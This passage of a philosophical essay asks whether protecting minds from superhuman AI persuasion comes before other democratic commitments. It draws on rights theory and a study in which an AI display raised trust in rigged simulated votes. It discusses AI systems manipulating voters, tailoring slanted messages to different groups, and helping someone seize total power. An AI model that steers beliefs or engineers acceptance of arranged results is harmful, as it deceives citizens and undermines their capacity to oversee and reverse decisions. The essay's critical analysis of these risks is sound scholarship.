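Newey is right that no formula will settle every case, but a country that planned ahead could answer the question about the charter more clearly. It could choose several thousand people at random and have their systems decline to discuss the charter for a year. If 55 per cent of this group voted yes, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else, conversations with the systems probably accounted for most of the difference. The group would still hear the systems' arguments second-hand from friends, so the comparison would tend to understate the effect. The comparison also couldn't show whether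 the extra 25 points came from manipulation or from better information, so people would still have to argue about that.

### Democracies have always shaped their voters

The strongest objection to any such test is that it requires something no democracy has ever had. The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representatives help to form the groups they speak for and those groups' preferences, rather than carrying to parliament preferences that citizens already have. An office cleaner, for example, may not think she shares interests with warehouse workers until a union or a party addresses them together.

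If Disch is right, no popular will has ever formed by itself, so there is none for AI systems to corrupt. Leaders, parties and media have produced political preferences for as long as people have voted, and discounting every vote they shaped would leave no votes to count.

This rules out independence as a test of a vote's authority. Some ways of forming preferences may still be better than others, and Disch herself judges legitimacy by whether a system of representation stays open to challenge. Someone who thinks minds need protection can reply that older kinds of influence were tolerable because rivals opposed them, critics could see them and voters could later reconsider. AI systems might remove these safeguards even if they used the same techniques as a good politician.

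The calculation with 10,001 voters supports the point about rivals, since the majority stayed as reliable as before when two persuaders pushed equally hard in opposite directions. But rivals help only on questions where they disagree. Newey mentions the nineteenth-century parliamentary debates about extending the vote to working-class men. Politicians mostly addressed others who could already vote, and even the movements outside parliament rarely thought of including women, so hardly any of the many rivals spoke for them. Competing AI systems that shared a blind spot would fail voters in the same way, and the blind spot could also mislead a long reflection.

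Critics can expose slanted information only if they can find out what voters were told. Everybody who buys a newspaper gets the same editorial, and an opponent can answer it the next morning. Opponents can't see a voter's private conversation with an AI system, which may tell farmers one thing about the charter and teachers another. Researchers could pose as different kinds of voters and publish the replies, and companies could publish the instructions they give their systems. These measures would let critics see some of what voters are told, but might miss a slant that builds up over months.

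A chance to reverse the decision helps if the influence on voters has changed by the time they vote again. Suppose the 101 voters whom a common source controls half the time must approve the charter again some years later. A bad charter would pass the first vote 26 per cent of the time. If an unrelated source were at work in the second vote, a bad charter would pass both only 7 per cent of the time, though a good charter would pass both only 55 per cent of the time. If the same source still held the same opinion and controlled either both votes or neither, a bad charter would pass both about 25 per cent of the time, so the second vote would achieve almost nothing.

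The reply to Disch is persuasive, but it supports particular institutions more than it supports the past. Two of the protections can survive AI systems if people design the systems and the campaign to preserve them, but the permanent charter removes the third by design.

### A trial that raised trust in the result

AI systems can also influence whether people accept the result of a vote they have lost. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and democracies depend on it because somebody loses every vote. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to strengthen losers' consent and tests it on 181 American crowd workers.

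Participants voted on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had first talked with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers chose about half to see a display of other people's views. Each figure on the display represented a real interviewee, and its position showed how strongly a language model predicted that person would support the proposal. These participants opened the profiles of at least three people with different views and could hear them describe their experiences in their own voices. Then everyone learned whether the proposal had passed.

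The researchers wanted to know how people react to losing, so they simulated the decisions and made the result always go against the participant. For each participant, they selected profiles whose average predicted support matched that result. Someone who favoured the higher minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw one that mostly supported it.

Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (90 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01). They also said they better understood how the decision was made. They were somewhat more willing to abide by it, but that effect was smaller and less certain. Their support for the policies themselves didn't clearly change. Among people who had given an interview, the estimates imply that the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and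 colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and taken the loss harder.

This could be good for democracy. The display didn't argue for any policy, and it seems to have helped people see their opponents as reasonable without giving up their own views. If a country ratified a sound charter by a fair vote, it would benefit from having the losing side react this way.

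But the display raised trust in decisions that no vote had produced. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing their own recorded voices among the profiles convinced them that the participants were genuine. They were, but the researchers had chosen which ones to show, so their presence didn't guarantee a genuine result. One participant who hadn't seen the display came closer to the truth in suspecting that the process was "rigged".

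The trial was small, and participants had little reason to investigate a simulated decision that would never affect them. No group saw a real result, so nobody can tell whether participants would have trusted a real one more. Even so, a rise in perceived legitimacy is weak evidence of actual legitimacy. A system's owners could use the same display to get people to accept a result the owners had arranged, and by Williams's principle, that acceptance wouldn't count if the display was its only cause.

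### When produced acceptance is earned

Newey's example of Boyle's law suggests that acceptance produced by power can still count if people could have discovered that what they accepted was wrong. A school's power over its pupils leads them to accept the law, but a pupil who doubts it can test it by blocking the end of a syringe and pressing the plunger. If the law were false, some pupils would find out and tell the others. A school can teach a constitution in a similar way if it includes the court cases that went wrong and the best arguments for changing it. The school is then partly responsible for its pupils' loyalty, but they could have discovered that the constitution didn't deserve it.

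Researchers could use the same standard to test AI-assisted deliberation. They could show some participants a genuine result and others a rigged one, using the same display, and tell everyone the truth afterwards. If both groups trusted the result equally, their trust would not be evidence that the vote was fair. Trust might be better evidence if the display let people inspect the full list of votes, or if an independent office chose the profiles. Researchers could test an AI adviser in a similar way, by deliberately giving it a few wrong conclusions and counting how many users still reached the right ones. In the example with the adviser, that number determined how reliable the majority was.

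To authorize the charter, people must also be able to act on what they discover. A voter who realizes that the case for it is misleading must be able to say so without losing access to the system she depends on for work or medical advice, and she needs some chance of changing the result. A charter that expired after ten years would give her that chance. By then people would have learned things from living under it that they could not have learned from a campaign. But if the charter also let the systems control what people heard about those ten years, a vote to renew it could carry as little authority as the first.

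## Whether protecting minds comes before every other commitment

Steered beliefs can weaken all four procedures. The last two steps of the argument are that the other floor commitments get their authority from these procedures, and that protecting minds is therefore prior to all of them. The argument supports only some meanings of "prior".

### Five ways to come first

One commitment can be prior to another in at least five ways:

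- In definition: nobody can explain what a divorce is without explaining what a marriage is.
- In justification: a parking fine is valid only because some law allows it.
- In enjoyment: the right to vote is worth little to a woman whose husband locks her in the house on polling day.
- In time: builders lay the foundations before they put up the walls.
- In conflict: an ambulance with its siren on goes ahead of the other cars at a junction, however many are waiting.

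Something can come first in time without mattering most. A climber puts on her boots before she ties on her rope, but if she had to climb without one of them, she would keep the rope. Step 6 of the argument is about justification. It doesn't imply that governments should protect minds before they do anything else, or that this protection should take priority in every conflict.

Priority in definition is the easiest kind to rule out, because one can explain what extinction, starvation or one-man rule is without mentioning manipulation. The freedom to dissent is a partial exception, since a person who only repeats opinions that a system gave her is hardly dissenting. Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, describes a similar overlap between freedom of movement and freedom of assembly. People usually have to travel to an assembly, so it would be inconsistent to accept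 freedom of assembly and reject every part of freedom of movement. But most of what protects minds is unrelated to dissent, just as most of freedom of movement is unrelated to assemblies.

### What people need in order to enjoy a right

The philosopher Henry Shue made the best-known argument that some rights come before the rest. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he calls a right basic if people must enjoy it in order to enjoy any other right. His main examples are physical security and subsistence, including food, clothing, shelter, and clean air and water.

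*What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) explains Shue's reason, which is that people who lack these guarantees are at the mercy of anyone who can threaten them. If a worker would starve without her job, her employer can stop her from joining a union by threatening to fire her, even though she has a legal right to join.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge offered the counterexample of a man who is being beaten and starved by kidnappers, but whose country firmly protects its citizens from losing their nationality. The kidnappers don't care about his nationality, so he seems to enjoy that right in full without having either food or safety. Yonehara replies that the man has his nationality but does not enjoy it *as a right*, which would require institutions that protect it against threats. If his country does nothing about kidnapping, he has only been lucky so far, because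 the kidnappers could take his papers and sell him abroad, where he couldn't prove his nationality or get help from home.

Protection of minds looks like a good candidate for a basic right in Shue's sense. An employer has to threaten a worker to keep her out of a union, whereas a persuasive enough system could convince her that she doesn't want to join, or talk her into signing away her pension. She would lose just as much as if she had been threatened, and she wouldn't know that anyone had taken anything from her.

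A persuader can take more from people when their rights depend on their own choices. Nickel points out that people can often waive a right or never use it, and a persuader can exploit this. But some guarantees don't leave people that choice. If a country delivers food to every household and nobody may sign her share away, a persuader might convince a woman that she doesn't deserve the food, but the food would still arrive.

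Persuaded voters could still end the deliveries. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that people may be able to build "treaty bots", AI systems engineered to enforce a permanent treaty or constitution. Treaty bots committed to feeding everyone would keep doing so whatever the public came to believe. But Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could enforce tyrannical rule. Making a guarantee of food permanent would also stop better-informed people from improving it.

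### Indispensable or merely useful

Nickel calls reasoning like Shue's a linkage argument. It starts from a right the audience already accepts, such as the right to vote, and defends a more controversial right by showing how much it supports the accepted one. The support is indispensable if no practical alternative could adequately replace it; otherwise it is at most very useful. Nickel thinks fair trials are indispensable to freedom of speech, because without them a government could jail its critics. Free schooling helps people take part in politics, but may not be indispensable.

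The support also depends on how fully a country puts each right into practice. Nickel calls this realisation sensitivity. He imagines a country that introduces free school meals because hungry children often do badly at school. At first only some schools serve them, and only on some days, so they do little for education. Years later most poor children eat properly and their schooling clearly benefits. Once all of them have enough to eat, spending more on meals does nothing further for education.

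Protecting minds probably works in a similar way. A rule that nobody enforces would do little for the other commitments, and once people can correct most of the effects of persuasion, stricter rules would add little. Many countries have fed their people and held honest elections while priests, parties and advertisers influenced everyone. Modest protection has therefore been enough for a decent version of the other guarantees, but superhuman persuasion could push a society below that level.

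Nickel also warns against crediting a right with things that would have happened without it. People hold protests in countries that forbid them, so the right to assemble deserves credit only for the difference it makes. Similarly, some people would see through a persuasive system without any rule to protect them. The more such people there are, the less the other commitments depend on the rule.

Essink, Quintavalla and Temperman (2023) tested whether human rights reinforce one another, partly by checking whether changes in one quantity help predict later changes in another. They found that certain social and economic rights do. Such evidence can show that one right supports another, but not that the first is indispensable. Nobody can yet run a similar test on protection against superhuman persuasion, because societies have hardly any experience of living with it.

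### The other commitments, one by one

The working list contains five commitments besides protecting minds. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each depends on protected minds and how much protected minds depend on it.

| Commitment | How much it needs protected minds | How much protected minds need it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | useful | indispensable |
| No seizure of total power | very useful | close to indispensable |
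| Subsistence | useful | very useful |
| Reversibility | indispensable, for at least some people | useful |
| Freedom to leave or dissent | close to indispensable | close to indispensable |

Survival is the most one-sided case, because reflection depends on survival more than survival depends on protected minds. In the words of an Oxford University Press blog post discussing Shue, "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead". But people with thoroughly steered beliefs could survive for a very long time if whoever steered them wanted them alive. Protected minds still make survival more likely. If a company persuaded voters that its research on deadly viruses was safe, they might abolish the inspections that prevent an accident. But good inspectors could keep the laboratory safe without the public understanding why.

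A ruler with total power could abolish the protection of minds, or keep it on paper and ignore it. If he chose to leave people's minds alone, they would be lucky in the way that Pogge's kidnapped man is lucky. Someone could gain total power through persuasion, as the charter shows, or with an army of obedient machines. Bostrom and Shulman want several parties to supervise and control any autonomous AI military or security force, which would make a coup harder even if public opinion were badly corrupted.

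Enforcing protection for minds could itself concentrate power. A system in one country can talk to people in every other, so someone would have to inspect AI systems everywhere. *Shue on Basic Rights* (Woodward, 2002) raises a similar problem for Shue's theory, arguing that it implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that follow from the theory. Several inspectorates that checked each other would be safer than one, though they might disagree about what counts as manipulation.

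Subsistence supports good judgment, but hunger's effect on it is easy to exaggerate. Nickel's example concerns children's schooling, and an adult who has missed a meal can still tell that a charter is unfair. People in extreme poverty have often understood their rulers very well. It would be worse if people got their food from the company whose charter they were voting on, because many would vote yes out of fear, even if nobody had persuaded them.

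Banning such a company's systems could leave people even worse off. Yonehara discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford's similar point about child labour. If a government bans it without giving families another way to live, the children may starve or turn to something worse, such as prostitution. A country that banned a manipulative system that people relied on for work would also have to replace their income.

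Protecting people's minds helps them keep what a subsistence guarantee gives them. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case for giving everyone at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe. Each share would be an enormous fortune, but a superhuman salesman could persuade its owner to give it all away unless the rules prevented that.

The best argument for protecting minds first concerns reversibility, because people won't use a power to undo a decision if they can no longer see anything wrong with it. This can happen even if nobody manipulates them. Bostrom and Shulman describe people who change their own motives without foreseeing a drawback, and then don't want to change back because of their new motives. They advise against early permanent choices that could remove the will to reverse them. For digital minds, they suggest saving earlier versions, which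 could examine a later change and veto it.

Humans can't save copies of themselves, so they need others whom the influence didn't reach. A few such people might be enough if they could notice the problem and the rest would still listen to them. Keeping decisions reversible also helps protect minds, because a country that fails to prevent manipulation this year can improve its rules next year.

Dissent and the protection of minds depend on each other about equally. A critic can warn people that a system is steering them only if her own judgment is sound enough to notice, and if the government silences her, the steering may continue unseen. But the two commitments can also conflict. Nickel uses the term "negative linkage argument" for an argument against one right on the grounds that it harms another. For example, a small party without money might have an AI system write its speeches, and the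 speeches might be extraordinarily persuasive. A regulator who strictly enforced the protection of minds might then have to silence the party, and a government could use the rule as an excuse to silence any party it disliked.

Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech has to be adapted for AI systems with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws limit the speech of billionaires. The comparison is helpful, but counting money is easier than distinguishing manipulation from a very good argument.

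By these verdicts, the protection of minds doesn't quite meet Shue's definition of a basic right, because people could enjoy some other guarantees without it. Even if it did, it wouldn't come before everything else. Shue holds that each basic right is necessary for the others, so people enjoy all of them or none. Protected minds, security and subsistence would then all depend on one another.

### A vote to allow torture

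Suppose AI systems steer voters through a year of conversations, and 90 per cent then vote to let the police torture people suspected of terrorism. The steering would be a good reason to ignore the vote. But even if nobody had steered the voters, their vote wouldn't make torture permissible, because they can't give the police permission to torture somebody else. The suspect's right not to be tortured doesn't depend on the voters accepting it, so they can't cancel it by changing their minds.

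Premise 5, that the other floor commitments get their authority from the four procedures, is therefore false for a ban on torture. Torture isn't on the working list, but in the chapter *Security and Subsistence*, Shue places freedom from torture and freedom from murder under the same right to physical security. A ban on exterminating humanity protects the same interest as the ban on murder, but for everyone at once, and it doesn't depend on a vote any more than the ban on murder does.

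Corrupted beliefs could still do terrible damage. Juries might acquit torturers, and police officers who would once have refused an order to torture might obey it. Governments might leave the treaties that forbid torture, which could weaken the legal ban because it depends partly on what governments accept. Eventually, hardly anyone might believe that torture is wrong, but it would still be wrong, just as Jupiter would still exist if a fault in every telescope on Earth hid it from astronomers.

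In *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, Nickel welcomes the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's distinction between four ways one right can support another: conceptual, normative, epistemic and causal. Protecting minds gives the ban on torture epistemic support, because it helps people recognize that torture is wrong, and causal support, because people who recognize this are more likely to enforce the ban. It doesn't give the ban normative support, which step 6 would need.

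A constructivist may object that the ban, like every moral truth, gets its authority from a procedure. But if that procedure excludes manipulated judgments, real people need protection from manipulation only so they can find out its result. The objection works for a cruder constructivism that uses people's actual judgments. On that view, a good enough persuader could make torture right, which is a strong reason to reject it.

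Bostrom and Shulman reason similarly about digital minds. They advise against creating minds that would probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist, particularly because their makers could have engineered that approval. If a mind's approval made creating it acceptable, its makers could do whatever they liked to it as long as they also made it grateful.

The other items depend partly on acceptance. Nickel quotes an argument by the philosopher James Griffin that if human rights protect an autonomous life, they must also protect life itself and the material means to live. That argument doesn't depend on anyone voting for subsistence, but people still have to decide how much each household should get and who should pay. For reversibility, they have to decide how large a majority may undo a decision, and how soon. Acceptance matters most for the ban on total power,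 because consent and voting are supposed to settle who may govern. Even there, people alive today can't consent to a permanent ruler on behalf of people who aren't born yet.

Justifying many terms of the other commitments therefore requires protected minds, but justifying the core of every one does not. The protection of minds may also have a core that doesn't depend on people accepting it. If manipulation wrongs people whether or not they object, the protection applies even without an uncorrupted vote. But then it has the same kind of authority as the ban on torture, which doesn't get its authority from the protection of minds. People would also still have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, and systems may already have influenced them.

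### Rules that a majority may not remove

Protecting minds could have a special status in a democracy without being the source of every other commitment. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should mostly leave policy to elected politicians but should protect the process by which voters choose and replace them. If a governing party passes a law banning its rivals from the ballot, judges may strike down that law, because the party is using its majority to prevent voters from removing it. Ely also wanted judges to protect minorities who face prejudice from the majority, since these minorities can't rely on the ordinary political process.

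Suppose the AI companies' allies win an election and then make it legal for AI systems to manipulate voters in the next one. On Ely's reasoning, judges could strike down the law without judging the allies' other policies. This gives protecting minds priority over ordinary legislation. But the same reasoning applies to free speech, the right to vote and an honest count, so protecting minds is one precondition of democracy among several. It also gives no reason to rank any of them above the ban on torture, which would matter even in a country without elections.

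Ely's approach works best when judges can recognize an attack on the process without judging the policy behind it. Judges can easily see that a party is missing from the ballot, but deciding whether a law lets companies corrupt voters' minds is much harder. If judges could strike down any law on that ground, they might use it against laws they disliked.

### Forst's right of all rights

The German philosopher Rainer Forst grounds all other rights in everyone's right to justification, not in the protection of minds. People who live under a set of basic rules must be able to take part as equals in justifying them. Nobody may demand what they deny to others, or impose values on others that those people could reasonably reject. Forst calls this "the right of all rights" because he understands a right as a justified claim, so anyone who asserts a right already has to be able to justify it to others.

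Forst's view seems to support protecting minds first. People whose opinions a system controls can hardly take part in justification as equals. A system that uses whatever works to get their agreement has caused them to agree, which is different from giving them a justification.

But for Forst, people have the right to justification whether or not they can use it. Small children have it, and so do people who have lost the ability to reason or who take no interest in the right. People in a thoroughly manipulated society would also have it, and would have a serious complaint even if none of them ever made it, because manipulation violates the right without taking it away. So if Forst is correct, the right to justification explains why minds need protection, just as it explains why people need a vote and freedom from domination.

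He also holds that a procedure can't produce more authority than went into it at the start. If a thousand clear-headed slave owners, free of all manipulation, wrote a constitution for themselves and their slaves, it would have no authority over the slaves. The owners would not have treated the slaves as equals to whom they owed a justification, and protecting the owners' minds wouldn't correct that.

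If Ariel Zylberman's *The Indivisibility of Human Rights* (2017) is right, the search for a first right may be mistaken. Zylberman argues that a commitment to one human right entails a commitment to another, and vice versa. This is a claim about consistency, so it can hold even in cases like Pogge's. The kidnapped man may well keep his nationality while he starves, but it would be inconsistent to insist on his right to a nationality and deny his right to food.

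### What to secure first

Which commitment should come first in time depends mostly on what people could still repair later. Extinction is permanent, and a ruler with total power and an army of machines might be impossible to remove. Corrupted minds are nearly as hard to repair, because people may not notice a steady influence until it has changed what they want. Subsistence is urgent even though a society can recover from a famine, because that recovery does nothing for the people who starved.

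Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting extreme AI persuasion until people have better defences, such as "guardian" AI systems that help them deal with more persuasive ones. The restrictions have to come early to be of much use, since people who have come to love a manipulative system may never agree to restrict it. They should certainly be in place before people vote on anything permanent. But a government can start feeding people while it is still working on these protections, because hungry people need food whatever they believe.

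### Twenty thousand lives

The most demanding kind of priority is what Rawls called lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" no matter what letters follow the first. He ranked the basic liberties above economic gains in this way, so a society may not give up even a little liberty to become much richer. He made an exception for societies where conditions don't yet allow people to exercise these liberties effectively.

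Rawls ranked the basic liberties, including freedom of thought, above wealth but not above people's safety, so giving the protection of minds the same rank wouldn't put it above safety. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, freedom from psychological oppression and freedom from physical assault are part of the same basic liberty. Forethought's essay on viatopia also mentions freedom of thought as one of Rawls's primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. Health is another primary good, so being useful whatever people want can't by itself put freedom of thought above health.

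Suppose a country of 50 million voters has a billion pounds to spend. It can buy vaccines that will save 20,000 lives, or hire inspectors who will reduce the share of voters under the influence of a manipulative system from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. If protecting minds has lexical priority, the country must hire the inspectors, even if the vaccines would save 20 million lives. If it faced the same choice every year, it would never buy the vaccines as long as more inspectors could free even one more voter.

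The reason for protecting minds is also a reason to doubt that protecting them always comes first. The inspectors would free 50,000 people from an influence that some of them might have overcome anyway. Without the vaccines, 20,000 people would lose every chance to think or decide anything. Nickel observes that even when one right is indispensable to another, we have only a very strong reason to secure it, which stronger reasons can outweigh.

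A defender of lexical priority could reply that the example leaves out lock-in. If the country is about to vote on a permanent charter, reducing manipulation slightly might prevent a disaster that lasts for centuries. This is sometimes true. For example, suppose 10,001 people vote independently, and the inspectors make each of them 0.2 percentage points more likely to judge the charter correctly.

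| Voters' accuracy without the inspectors | Voters' accuracy with them | Chance that the majority is right without them | Chance that the majority is right with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.8% | 52.0% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 49.9% | 50.1% | 42% | 58% |
| 48.0% | 48.2% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

Suppose also that the charter is bad and would eventually cause 200,000 deaths. In the middle row, the inspectors would save about 32,000 lives on average, so the country should choose them over the vaccines. In the other two rows, the inspectors would save fewer than 100, so the country should buy the vaccines. Ordinary weighing gives the right answer in all three cases, while lexical priority requires choosing the inspectors every time.

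In practice, nobody would know which row the country was in, so it should spend more on protecting minds than its best guess about the voters would justify, especially before a permanent decision. Engineers keep a similar safety margin when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Once the country has a comfortable margin, it should spend the next billion on vaccines.
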